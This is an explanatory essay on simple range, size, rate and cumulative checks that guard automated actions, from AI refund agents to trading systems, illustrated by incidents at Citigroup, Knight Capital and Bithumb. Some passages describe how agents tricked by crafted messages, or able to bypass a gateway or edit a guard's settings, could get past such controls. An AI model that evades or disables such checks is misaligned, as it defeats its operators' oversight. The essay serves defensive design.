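# Plausibility limits on autonomous actions: do simple range, size and rate checks prevent harm?

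## What a plausibility limit is, and the conditions for it to work

A plausibility limit is a simple check that stops or flags an action whose size, speed or running total is far from normal. It is separate from the system that decides on the action. Exchanges limit orders this way, chemical plants limit pressures and temperatures, and hospitals limit drug doses. More recently, software companies have built such limits for programs that use a language model to act on someone's behalf.

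An online shop might let such a program issue refunds. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken, and the program looks up the order and decides to refund $40. If it misread a number, or if someone wrote a message to trick it, the program might decide to pay $4,000, or to pay $40 a hundred times. So the shop puts a few lines of ordinary code between the program and the payment system. The code allows only one refund per order, and none above the purchase price.

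Brooker gives this pair of rules in *Agent Safety is a Box* and points out that they let the shop calculate exactly how much money can leave as refunds, without having to foresee each new trick. If the shop has sold a thousand kettles at $40 each, the program can pay out at most $40,000. The rules only cap the loss, so a program that wrongly refunded every kettle would break neither of them.

### Between the decision and the effect

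Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines an agent as something that runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is a program the agent can use, for instance to search the order database, send an email or pay a refund. As Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*, the language model only emits a structured request, and other code carries it out. This request is called a tool call, and for the kettle it would contain the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount. Until other code runs it, the tool call is a proposed action and no money has moved.

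Here, a guard is a check in that gap, outside the deciding system, that can pass, question or stop a proposed action. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, calls these three outcomes allow, prompt and deny. The choice depends on the tool, its arguments, the current state of the run and the policy in force.

The state matters because a well-formed request can still be wrong. To recognize that a $4,000 refund is wrong, the guard needs the price of the kettle and the list of earlier refunds. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes another guard for agents, which therefore grounds each proposed call in trusted evidence before deciding on it. In the shop, the guard should take the price from the order records and never from the agent, since an agent that has misread the price will pass on the error.

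AWS sells a guard of this type, which became generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). It sits at a gateway that the agent's tool calls pass through. According to Brooker, the environment in which the agent runs can send network traffic only to that gateway. The guard's effectiveness depends largely on this conventional network restriction, because without it an agent could bypass the checks.

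The same applies to systems other than language models. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade association, places the same check on order size at up to three points: with the trader, with the broker and at the exchange. The check is the same comparison of two numbers whether a person or a trading algorithm decided on the order.

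### Absurdity bounds and plausibility monitors

The simplest limit is an absurdity bound, a fixed limit so far beyond legitimate use that crossing it almost certainly means an error. If a shop's most expensive item costs $600, a $5,000 ceiling on any refund is an absurdity bound. This limit works without order records, and nobody has to revisit it until the shop starts selling much more expensive items.

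A plausibility monitor is a running check that compares an action or a reading with what is expected from history or other signals. A shop that normally refunds thirty orders a day might have a monitor hold the agent's refunds for review after the hundredth in a day. The monitor can catch a fault long before it becomes absurdly large, but it needs data on what is normal, and somebody has to choose how large a departure from normal should trigger it.

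The limit in the purchase price rule changes with each order, but the shop's records give it to the cent. Few actions have such an exact maximum. No database holds the right size for a share purchase or the right number of files to delete in a clean-up, so whoever sets those limits has to guess, and much of the trouble with plausibility limits comes from that guesswork.

These checks have different names in different fields. "Limit check" is common for instruments and spacecraft. NASA's *core Flight System (cFS) Limit Checker (LC)* compares spacecraft readings with preset thresholds, issues a message when one meets its threshold condition, and can start a script of commands in response. In process plants the threshold is called a trip point, the value at which protective equipment shuts something down. A related safeguard, the interlock, makes a dangerous action impossible unless set conditions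 hold. Traders speak of fat-finger limits, named after typing errors such as an extra zero. FIA uses that name for a maximum quantity per order and separately lists a price tolerance, which is the furthest an order's price may be from a reference such as the current market price. Programmers say "sanity check", which describes all of these checks well, because they rule out what is obviously wrong without confirming that the rest is right.

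Limits also differ in what happens when an action breaches them. A hard limit stops the action, and the user or agent cannot override it. A soft limit gives a warning that the user or agent can override. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority to a Citigroup trading firm, over a mistyped order and other failings, distinguishes "hard" and "soft" blocks in this way. Hospital infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a vein, also have both kinds of limit. According to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Infusion Pumps* (2020), a nurse can override a soft stop without changing the settings, while a hard stop blocks the infusion until someone reprograms the pump.

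A hard limit is one that a particular person or program cannot override. Whoever sets the limit can still change it, and for limits on a trader's position, FIA wants that to be staff independent of trading wherever possible. If a soft limit's warning goes only to the software agent that triggered it, the system whose judgement is in doubt also decides whether to heed the warning.

### Neighbouring safeguards

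A limit restricts how much an action can do, which is separate from the permission that determines who may take it. The two are easy to confuse, partly because they often share a line of code. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a refund rule that allows only the user John to process refunds, which is a permission, and caps refunds at $500, which is a limit. Tightening the permission would not change the cap. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) makes the point about teams of agents with different roles, noting that filtering the team can remove an unsuitable specialist but doesn't make the refund tool check the amount.

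A content classifier is a program that estimates what a text means, for example whether a customer's message contains an attempt to hijack the agent. It outputs a score, which clever wording can shift. A limit checks a quantity, and wording doesn't change the fact that $4,000 exceeds $40. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* accordingly separates rules on the values in a request and on what has already happened in a session from rules that consult a content-safety score, though one policy can combine all of them. A classifier may also detect signs of fraud in a request for exactly $40, which a limit on the amount can't do.

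A person approving an action can use information that no threshold contains. A clerk reviewing a refund, for example, can telephone the customer. But clerks are slow and expensive, and a shop that wanted a person to check every refund would have little use for an agent. Designers often combine the two safeguards, using a soft limit to flag the few actions that a person should review.

Training or instructing the agent to behave well changes which actions it proposes, but not what happens to a bad proposal. Brooker grants that alignment and careful prompting help a lot, chiefly with how often an agent succeeds and at what cost, but argues that they are not enough for safety. People want agents for their flexibility, which also makes it hard to guarantee their behavior from within the agent itself. Brooker works on the product that AWS sells for enforcing limits outside the agent, but the argument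 doesn't depend on that product. An agent that reliably passes large refund requests to a manager still leaves the shop exposed if the next version of the model is worse or an attack succeeds. However, the claim that no stray prompt can get past an external policy is true only of the quantity in the rule, and an agent can do plenty of damage in quantities that no rule mentions.

### Plausible and harmful, absurd and right

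A guard makes an error when it stops or questions an acceptable action (a false alarm) or lets a harmful one pass (a missed fault).

The AWS refund rule contains a false alarm. The stated requirement is "$500 or less", but the code tests whether the amount is less than 500, so a refund of exactly $500, which the shop meant to allow, fails the test. The error is minor, but it shows how easily a limit can differ from what was intended.

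Missed faults are harder to spot, because the limit does not trigger. An infusion pump calculates its flow rate from the dose the nurse enters and the drug concentration in its settings. If that concentration is lower than the real one, the pump delivers an overdose, as Patient Safety Solutions explains in its *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*. Suppose the order is for 5 milligrams an hour and the bag holds 2 milligrams per millilitre, but the nurse enters 1. The pump runs at 5 millilitres an hour and the patient receives 10 milligrams an hour, double the ordered dose. The screen still shows 5 milligrams an hour, so a limit on the dose does not catch the error. Patient Safety Solutions recommends a hard minimum for the concentration, which catches the mistake if the wrong entry falls below it.

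People can split a large action to fit it under a size limit. Citigroup staff did this in 2018, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, when they divided a share purchase in two to get under an exchange's limit of €20 million per order. The first part went through without its matching sale, moved the price and lost the firm $2.7 million.

A plausibility limit can also reject a correct value. On 20 April 2020 the main US oil futures contract, for May delivery, settled at minus $37.63 a barrel. It had never traded below zero before, so a limit that rejected negative prices would have seemed very safe. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), an order by the US regulator of futures markets, the broker's software rejected the negative prices as errors. Customers holding linked contracts could not see the true price when they most needed to act, and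 once it was below zero they could not enter orders to sell. The firm's credit system received no negative prices either, so it overvalued those accounts and did not try to close positions that it would otherwise have closed. The exchange operator had been issuing notices about possible negative prices since 3 April, and the broker had begun testing a change to its software but had not finished it. It later compensated 272 customers for losses of more than $82.57 million.

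### The six conditions

The argument for simple limits is that they don't require working out the right action. Deciding whether a customer deserves a refund takes judgement about the customer, the product and consumer law. Comparing 4,000 with 40 takes one line of code, which runs instantly, gives the same answer every time and is easy to test. But such a comparison prevents harm only if six conditions hold.

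1. The fault shows as an extreme value: the wrong action is larger, faster or more frequent than the right ones. This fails when the wrong action has an ordinary size, like a $40 refund for a kettle that works.

2. Legitimate actions seldom reach that value. This fails when honest business is uneven, as when a product recall makes five hundred refunds in a day entirely proper.

3. The true value reaches the guard before the action takes effect. This fails when the guard works from a mistaken or outdated figure, as with the pump, or when the figure arrives after the money has gone.

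4. The guard does not fail together with what it guards. This fails when both rely on the same faulty price list or the same crashed server, or when the agent can edit the guard's settings.

5. Stopping does less harm than going on. This fails when the action is one that somebody urgently needs, such as a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure or a sale in a collapsing market (exchanges that halt all trading after a sharp price move face the same problem on a larger scale).

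6. The people or programs under the limit do not adapt to it. This fails when they cut one large action into several small ones, or find a route that has no guard on it.

The kettle shop easily meets most of these conditions. Its records give an exact ceiling, and a customer can wait a day for $40. This makes it a good first example, though a more favorable one than most.

The failures also differ in how much harm the limit adds. If faults come in ordinary sizes, the limit relies on a wrong figure, or people evade it by staying under the threshold, most of the harm would have happened without the limit, and the rest comes from people being careless because they trust it. Frequent false alarms and dangerous stops are worse in this respect, because the limit itself does damage. The oil traders, for example, would have been better off that afternoon with software that accepted any number the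 exchange sent.

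## Limits on the size of an action

Every limit on size compares the proposed action with some other number. That number can be the purchase price, as in the kettle shop, a constant that somebody chose years ago, or an estimate of how large this particular action should be. The choice of number determines which errors the guard catches.

### Ranges, ratios and powers of ten

The shop's $5,000 ceiling on refunds is one end of an absolute range:

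a ≤ x ≤ b

Here x is the size of the action, and the guard allows the action only if x lies between a and b. The upper limit gets most of the attention, but the lower limit also catches errors, such as a drug concentration that a nurse enters too low. Financial firms keep tables of these limits. Equiduct's *Risk Management Layer* (2025), which describes the order checks at a European stock exchange, includes a sample table in which one firm can send orders of up to €10 million for shares from the London market, €150,000 for Paris and €50,000 for Lisbon.

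A fixed limit works badly when it has to cover things of very different sizes. *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), a statement from the US securities regulator, the SEC, reports that the broker Merrill Lynch allowed 5 million shares per order in a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day, so an order for three months of normal trading would have passed. Merrill's erroneous orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, and two stocks briefly lost 99% of their price. Once the SEC was investigating, Merrill cut some other limits from 25 million shares to 50,000. It could do this and go on trading only because its ordinary orders were far below the old limits.

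A relative limit avoids this problem by dividing the action by a reference, r, that changes with circumstances:

x / r ≤ c

For share orders, r is often the stock's average daily volume, the number of shares traded on a typical day. With c at 30%, the guard would stop any order above 23,700 shares in the stock that Merrill left exposed, and any order above 3 million in a stock that trades 10 million a day. Nobody has to set a separate limit for each stock, but the guard now needs a correct value of r. Price checks work the same way, with a market price as the reference. Equiduct's guard rejects an order priced more than a set percentage away from the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. If there is no valid midpoint, it uses the price of the last trade, and failing that, the previous day's closing price.

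An order-of-magnitude alarm measures how far the action is from an expected value, e, in powers of ten:

|log₁₀(x / e)| > k

The base-10 logarithms of 10, 100 and 1,000 are 1, 2 and 3, so the formula roughly counts extra zeros. Ratios below one have negative logarithms, but the vertical bars drop the minus sign, so $2,800 and $28 both score 1 when the right amount is $280. The guard flags the action when the score is above k.

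One extra zero scores exactly 1, so a guard meant to catch it needs a k slightly below 1. With k at 0.9, the guard flags any amount more than about eight times too large or too small. The logarithm is undefined for zero and negative amounts, so the code needs a separate rule for them. The alarm is deliberately insensitive to small errors. A doubling scores only 0.3, so the doubled drug dose from the mis-set infusion pump would go through. This insensitivity also allows e to be a rough estimate, since an e that is off by a factor of two shifts the score by only 0.3, which hardly matters when the error is a thousandfold.

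### $81 trillion instead of $280

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion when it meant to send $280. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280*, a reprint of the Financial Times's report, says that in March a screen for possible sanctions violations had blocked four payments, totaling $280, to an account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so the technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand in a backup program that staff rarely used. The program's amount field came already filled with 15 zeros, and the employee didn't delete them.

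A second employee, whose job was to check the transaction, also missed the error, and the bank processed the payment at the start of the next business day. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the posting. The bank reversed the entry several hours later.

The ratio of $81 trillion to $280 is about 290 billion, or 10^11.5, so the error scores 11.5 on the order-of-magnitude formula. An alarm with k set anywhere from 1 to 11 would have caught it. The bank could have taken the expected value from its records of the original payments. Even without that value, a program that refused any credit larger than Citigroup's own market value, about $150 billion, would have stopped this one, which was about 540 times that limit. The sum was also more than one and a half times the market value of all the companies in the S&P 500 share index (Fortune, 2025).

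Citigroup lost very little from the missing check. CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account* quotes a statement in which the bank maintained that nobody could actually have executed a payment of this size and that its other controls would have stopped any money from leaving. That is believable, because the entry ran between two of the bank's own ledgers. No bank has $81 trillion to send, so the size of the error itself gave some protection. A large bank can pay $900 million, however, and in 2020 Citigroup mistakenly sent about that much to creditors of the cosmetics company Revlon. Getting the money back took more than two years and a long legal battle.

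*Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss* (Gillespie, 2025) describes an error that falls between these two. Also in April 2024, an employee in Citigroup's wealth-management business pasted an account number into the field for the dollar amount and almost moved about $6 billion. A ceiling at the bank's market value would have allowed the transfer, but the amount was more than a thousand times the intended one, so it scores above 3 on the order-of-magnitude alarm. Staff found the error on the next business day. Citigroup has since set up a companywide tool to help vet large, anomalous payments.

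Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and thirteen in 2023, according to an internal report seen by the Financial Times. Former regulators and bank risk managers considered near misses of that size unusual, but banks do not have to report them, so there are no public figures to show how common they are at other banks.

### The $444 billion basket

Two years earlier, another Citigroup error had reached the market. In that case several safeguards worked, but the bank still lost $48 million. Two British regulators investigated, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices conduct in the markets. The PRA's notice also covers the split share purchase of 2018.

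On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a client asked Citigroup's London firm to sell futures on an index of shares from around the world. The trade would expose the firm to a fall in share prices, so a trader decided to offset part of that risk by selling $58 million of European shares as a basket, a set of orders in many stocks that go out together. The tool for working out a basket's contents was unavailable, so the trader used the order-entry program directly.

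The program had two fields for the size of a basket, one for a value in dollars and the other for a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the program built a $444 billion basket of 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader checked the result, but only in one field, which normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index's last closing price. The data feed for that price was down, so the program used a default of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, which had the digits the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

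At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. By the PRA's count, 65 came from hard limits and the rest from soft ones. The window had one button to override the soft warnings and another to cancel everything, and the trader could use either without scrolling through the list. The trader overrode the soft warnings, and the hard limits cancelled 58 of the 349 orders. A final window then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

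The remaining orders went to a trading algorithm, which split each one into small sales scheduled across the whole day and began selling. Within five minutes, the MSCI Europe ex UK index, which covers the shares in the basket, fell to just over 4% below its previous close. The regulators note that the fall coincided with the sales but do not formally attribute it to them. The trader cancelled the unsold remainder at 09:10. The table shows what happened to the basket at each guard, using the FCA's figures.

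| Guard | Threshold | Effect on 2 May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on each stock order | $2 billion, or 200 million shares | Cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Soft limits on each stock order | $50 million, or 30% of average daily volume | Produced most of the 711 warnings; the trader overrode them |
| Soft limit on the whole basket | $100 million | Gave a warning with no amount in it; the trader overrode it |
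| Final confirmation window | None | Showed about $196 billion; the trader clicked "OK" |
| Checks on entry to the algorithm | Missing data or a closed market | Refused 7 orders worth $7 billion |
| Alerts to monitoring staff | $25 million per order | Sent 284 alerts; staff did not escalate them |
| Four limits during trading | Various, including a 15% price move | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
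| No guard | None | Left 42 orders worth $24.6 billion running until the trader cancelled them |

In its public summary, the FCA says Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket. That figure includes the seven orders refused for missing data and closed markets. Those orders would have been refused at any size, so the size limits blocked $248 billion. This is more than half the basket, but the firm meant to sell only $58 million, and it sold $1.4 billion before the trader stopped the sale.

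The hard limit of $2 billion per stock seems high for a desk that was trying to sell $58 million in total. The average order in the wrong basket was worth $1.3 billion, so the limit blocked only the largest orders. Three days after the incident, Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million.

The soft limits produced hundreds of warnings about the error. To read them all, the trader would have had to go through forty screens of 18 lines. The most important warning, about the whole basket, was at the bottom. Because the index price was missing, it gave no amount and said only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", where "wave notional" means the total value of a basket. Even a fairly careful reader would have missed this warning in such a long list.

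ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Union's markets regulator, recommends requiring traders to give some active input, such as retyping the order's details, before they can override a soft limit. Retyping would catch a typing error, but it might not have helped here, because a trader who had mistaken one field for the other could have typed 58 million into the same field again.

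The limit on price moves suspends the sale of a stock once its price has moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. That percentage was 5% until March 2020, when staff raised it to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed it until after the incident, in which it suspended eight orders worth $2.4 billion. The PRA concluded that the firm would have sold significantly less with the limit at 5%. Even at 5%, the limit would have reduced the damage rather than prevented it, because a price has to fall before the limit suspends the sale.

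The staff who were supposed to watch the orders did not help stop this one. The desk responsible for the alerts was on leave, and its stand-in was answering clients' questions about the falling market and did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup's own order. A separate monitoring team used a system that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about orders suspended for sending messages too fast. That team sent an email about the matter 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

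### Would one limit on the basket have been enough?

Citigroup had no hard limit in London on the value of a whole basket, although its New York desk had used one since May 2013. The FCA found that with such a limit "the trading incident would not have occurred". The PRA's wording on this point varies between "would have" and "could have".

The figures support the regulators. New York's limit was $4 billion, and the mistaken basket was 111 times that. Any threshold from just above $58 million to just below $444 billion would have separated the intended basket from the one entered, so nobody needed to choose the number with much care. But it had to be a hard limit that the trader could not override, because the trader had overridden a soft limit on the same quantity, set at a much stricter $100 million, along with the other warnings.

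The finding assumes that the limit would have had a usable value to compare. The soft limit on the basket had none, because the index price was missing. If a hard limit had taken its value from the field that the trader checked, it would have compared −$58 million with $4 billion and passed the basket. The program could have calculated the true value by adding up the 349 orders, as it evidently did to show the correct total for the remaining orders in the final window. A hard limit that used this sum, or that refused any basket without a value, would have stopped all the orders. The regulators are therefore right about a well-built limit on the basket, but not about one that relied on the field the trader checked.

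Other limits would have stopped the trade without needing an index price. Citigroup had a hard limit at 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but it applied only to orders that went to exchanges without passing through the bank's algorithms. The FCA found that this limit would have cancelled every order in the basket if it had covered them. It compares the number of shares ordered with the number usually traded, so it doesn't need a price. A ceiling on the quantity field would also have worked. At $7,684.40 a unit, New York's $4 billion limit equals about 520,000 units, and the trader had entered 58 million.

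A $4 billion limit would still let through a smaller error of the same kind. If the trader had meant to sell $500,000 of shares and typed that number into the wrong field, the basket would have been worth $3.8 billion, which is below the limit. Spread evenly over 349 stocks, that is $11 million per order, below every dollar threshold that Citigroup applied to single orders. The only remaining checks would have been the soft limit on the basket and perhaps some warnings about trading volume. The algorithm would have sold the shares over a full day, more gradually than in May 2022, but the total is nearly three times what the firm sold by mistake.

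Citigroup added both missing limits on 13 May 2022, setting them at $4 billion for the basket and 95% of daily volume. For errors of this smaller size, the lower limit of $250 million per stock adds little. The daily volume limit is the more useful of the new guards because it tightens automatically for thinly traded stocks.

### The quantity that does the harm

No limit on individual orders could have controlled the total size of the basket. With 349 orders, a ceiling of $2 billion each allows a total of $698 billion, and the reduced ceiling of $250 million still allows $87 billion. Markets react to the total that somebody is trying to sell, which a check on one stock at a time does not measure.

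An error at Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, shows the same gap. In February 2026, an employee paying out promotional rewards entered bitcoin as the unit instead of Korean won. Bithumb held about 42,000 bitcoin, according to The Asia Business Daily's *FSS Extends Probe into Bithumb's 'Ghost Coins' Until End of Month*. It credited 249 users with about 620,000 bitcoin, as The Korea Times (2026) reported, and later reimbursed users about $1.6 million.

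Bithumb's holdings are a good reference for a relative limit, because an exchange cannot honor a payout of coins it doesn't have. The payout was almost 15 times the holdings, but the average credit was only about 2,500 bitcoin, or 6% of them. A guard would have had to compare the total payout with the holdings to catch the error, because a typical credit would have passed on its own. Bithumb's system compared neither the individual credits nor the total with the holdings. Another report in The Asia Business Daily, *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*, explains that the system did not block payouts above the holdings.

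Exchanges also have size limits. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires a trading venue to keep orders of unusually large value or volume out of its order book. This is a sensible second barrier against a trader who sends one enormous order, but it was of little use in May 2022 because Citigroup's algorithm split every order into pieces before sending it on. The $189 billion that reached the algorithm was visible only inside the firm, and the exchanges received a stream of ordinary-looking sales. This is how algorithms normally sell large positions, not an attempt to get around a limit, so a check on total size has to act before the order is split.

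A measurement of the whole account finally exposed the error. At 09:07 the trader looked at a screen that showed the firm's market exposure from all its trades combined. It should have been about $1.1 billion on the side that gains when shares rise, but it was $800 million on the opposite side and growing quickly. This figure didn't depend on which field the trader had used or on the missing index price. A guard on the account could have tripped on the same figure, but only after hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, because the exposure changes as the trades go through.

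A size limit also has to use the right unit. A limit of one million on the number entered would have allowed Bithumb's 620,000 in either currency, although 620,000 won is only about $400. In 2018 the broker Samsung Securities also entered the wrong unit when it paid its employees a dividend, typing 1,000 shares instead of 1,000 won. It credited them with 2.8 billion shares that did not exist. Some employees sold theirs, and the share price fell sharply.

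In each of these cases, the amount was wrong by a factor equal to the value of one unit measured in the other. Citigroup's basket was about 7,700 times too large because an index unit cost about $7,700. Bithumb's payout was too large by a factor equal to the price of a bitcoin in won. Size limits work well against this kind of mistake because the factor is usually enormous. They don't help when the two units have nearly the same value. A payment made in euros instead of dollars might be off by about a tenth, which is well within the ordinary variation of payments.

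A guard can convert all amounts to a common unit before comparing them, as Equiduct does with euros. But the conversion needs a price, which can be missing or wrong, and this is a good reason to limit both value and volume. The rules for firms that trade by algorithm, in a chapter called *Resilience of Trading Systems*, require separate maximums for value and volume on every order. A maximum volume works without a price, as a ceiling on index units would have done at Citigroup. A maximum value catches an order for a modest number of very expensive shares, which a volume limit would allow.

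Neither limit restricts how many orders a firm sends. With a maximum of €10 million per order, a faulty program that sends a thousand permitted orders can trade €10 billion. Equiduct can therefore cap the total value that a firm trades in a day.

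## Limits on speed and on running totals

A program that repeats an ordinary order can do as much damage as one that sends a single enormous order. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the main US rule on such errors, gives the example of a faulty trading algorithm that keeps placing orders for 300 shares at $20. Each order is worth $6,000, so no sensible size limit would stop it. But algorithms could already place more than 1,000 orders a second, so if staff took two minutes to notice, the program would have sent more than 120,000 orders, worth over $720 million.

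To catch such a flood, a guard needs a record of earlier actions as well as the current one.

### Frequency, slew and cumulative caps

A frequency cap limits the number of actions in a given time, such as 100 orders a second or 20 emails an hour.

A slew limit restricts how far a value may change in one step:

|new value − old value| ≤ d

A slew limit suits settings better than payments. Suppose a program sets the kettle shop's prices, and a slew limit lets each price change by at most 2% an hour. If the program mistakenly tries to cut the $40 kettle to $4, it can lower the price only to $39.20 in the first hour and needs 114 hours to reach $4. The limit doesn't block the $4 price, but it gives the shop almost five days to notice the mistake.

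A cumulative cap limits the total since some starting point:

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ C

Robinhood (2026), an online broker, offers one on a payment card for AI agents, where the customer can set a monthly spending limit.

Frequency caps and slew limits are both rate caps. They slow the harm from a fault, but given enough time they allow any amount of it. A cumulative cap limits the total loss between resets, but a faulty program can use up the whole allowance in the first second. A reset also lets an agent spend two allowances in quick succession. With a limit of $1,000 a month, it can spend $1,000 just before midnight on the last day and another $1,000 just after.

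### The token bucket

A count that restarts every hour has the same weakness, so programmers often use a token bucket instead. The bucket is a number that the guard stores. It starts at a maximum, b, and refills at a steady rate, r, until it is full again. Each action uses up one token, and when no whole token is left, the guard delays or refuses the action. In any period of length T, the number of actions therefore cannot exceed

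b + rT

Suppose the shop's bucket holds 10 tokens and gains 4 an hour. If 10 returns arrive together on Monday morning, the agent can refund them all at once, and an eleventh customer waits 15 minutes. Over a day the bucket allows up to 106 refunds, well above the usual 30.

Suppose the agent develops a fault and refunds one order every second. With only the purchase price rule and the limit of one refund per order, it would pay out $40,000 for a thousand kettles in under 17 minutes. With the bucket, it would make ten refunds in the first ten seconds and then only four an hour, so reaching the thousandth would take more than ten days. If someone checks the refunds once a day, the loss is at most $4,240.

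The bucket's size limits the size of a burst, and the refill rate limits the long-run pace. In the SEC's example, a bucket of 500 orders that refills at 50 a second would cut the 120,000 orders to 6,500. These would still be worth $39 million, so a fast trading system with a rate cap also needs a cumulative cap. The same code can also count dollars, so a $6,000 order uses 6,000 tokens.

### A drift too small for any single check

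Some faults are neither large nor fast. Suppose the shop normally gives 20 to 40 refunds a day, with an average of 30, and the agent starts to approve about six bad ones a day. The average rises to 36, which is within the normal daily range. The busiest days rise to about 46, which is still below a ceiling of 50 a day, so the check would miss the fault and the shop would lose about $88,000 in a year.

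A cumulative-sum detector, often called CUSUM, adds up the daily surplus:

S = max(0, S + x − expected − slack)

Here x is the day's count and S is the running sum, which starts at zero. The slack is a small amount that the guard ignores each day so that normal variation does not build up. A common choice is half the drift one wants to catch, which in this case is 3. The guard raises an alarm when S passes a threshold, here 20. With an expected value of 30, a week of the fault might look like this:

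| Day | Refunds (x) | x − 30 − 3 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 39 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 31 | −2 | 7 |
| 5 | 38 | 5 | 12 |
| 6 | 37 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 | 38 | 5 | 21 |

The alarm comes on the seventh day, after 42 bad refunds worth $1,680, although every day was within the normal range. Taking the maximum with zero keeps S from going negative in quiet periods. Without it, a slow month would push S far below zero, and a later fault would have to bring it back up before the alarm could sound.

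A drift smaller than the slack usually goes undetected. With two bad refunds a day, for example, S tends to fall by one a day. If the shop keeps recalculating the expected value from the last thirty days, a lasting fault becomes part of the average and S stops growing. If the shop never recalculates it, growing sales will set off the alarm even when nothing is wrong. Counting refunds per hundred orders corrects for growth in sales, but not for a change in how often kettles break.

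### The software circuit breaker

A software circuit breaker guards the calls that one program makes to another. It works differently from exchange-wide trading halts, which are also called circuit breakers. When the breaker is "closed", calls go through, as current does in a closed electrical circuit.

While the breaker is closed, it lets calls through and counts failures. After, say, five failures in a row, it opens and blocks every call for the next 60 seconds. It then becomes half-open and lets one trial call through. The breaker closes if that call succeeds and opens for another 60 seconds if it fails.

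Suppose the shop's payment service breaks down for an hour and the agent retries a refund every second. It sends 3,600 requests without a breaker and about 65 with one. The difference matters most when the refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost, because every retry may then pay the customer again. AI agents stuck in a loop can repeat calls in the same way.

The usual circuit breaker counts only errors, so it stays closed and lets through a flood of calls that succeed. Its automatic restart also suits an outage better than a bug, because a payment service may well recover within a minute, but a bug will still be there after the pause. For actions that move money, the breaker should stay open until a person has found the cause.

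### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, for itself and its customers. For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, one of its programs flooded the market with orders, which cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened.

The program was a router, which received customers' orders (parent orders) and sent them to exchanges as one or more child orders. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this count to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg, which remained on the servers but would no longer stop when an order was complete.

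In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders without pause. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information did not reach the router.

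The router turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for 397 million shares. (The SEC's press release gives more than 4 million as the number of orders, but its formal order gives that figure for completed trades and mentions only "millions" of orders.) Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, meaning it sold them without owning them. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

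The average trade was for about 100 shares. If nearly all the trades added to the final positions, the average trade was worth roughly $1,700, far below any limit on order size. Knight had a price limit, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened for use in the opening auction, and the 212 orders were of this type.

Staff had several chances to stop the fault. From about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily kept trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. Because several kinds of trade ended up there, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display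 the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

### How soon the missing guards would have fired

Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account's gross position (the value of shares held plus shares sold short), but had not linked the account to any control that could stop orders. Another trading group at the firm had strategies that shut down automatically when they breached profit-and-loss limits.

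The SEC's figures allow a rough estimate of what such guards would have done. The estimate assumes that the router traded at a constant pace for the full 45 minutes, that all 212 customer orders were active from the start, and that each was for 1,000 shares. Under these assumptions, the router traded about 690 shares a second for each customer order, and the unwanted gross position grew by about $2.5 million a second. The $500 million limits in the table are invented for comparison, and the position limits count only the unwanted trades.

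| Guard | Limit | Fires after | Unwanted gross position by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares out compared with shares in | 1,000 shares per customer order | 1.4 seconds | Almost none |
| Gross position in the 33 Account | $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $2 million |
| Gross position of the firm | $500 million | 3.4 minutes | $500 million |
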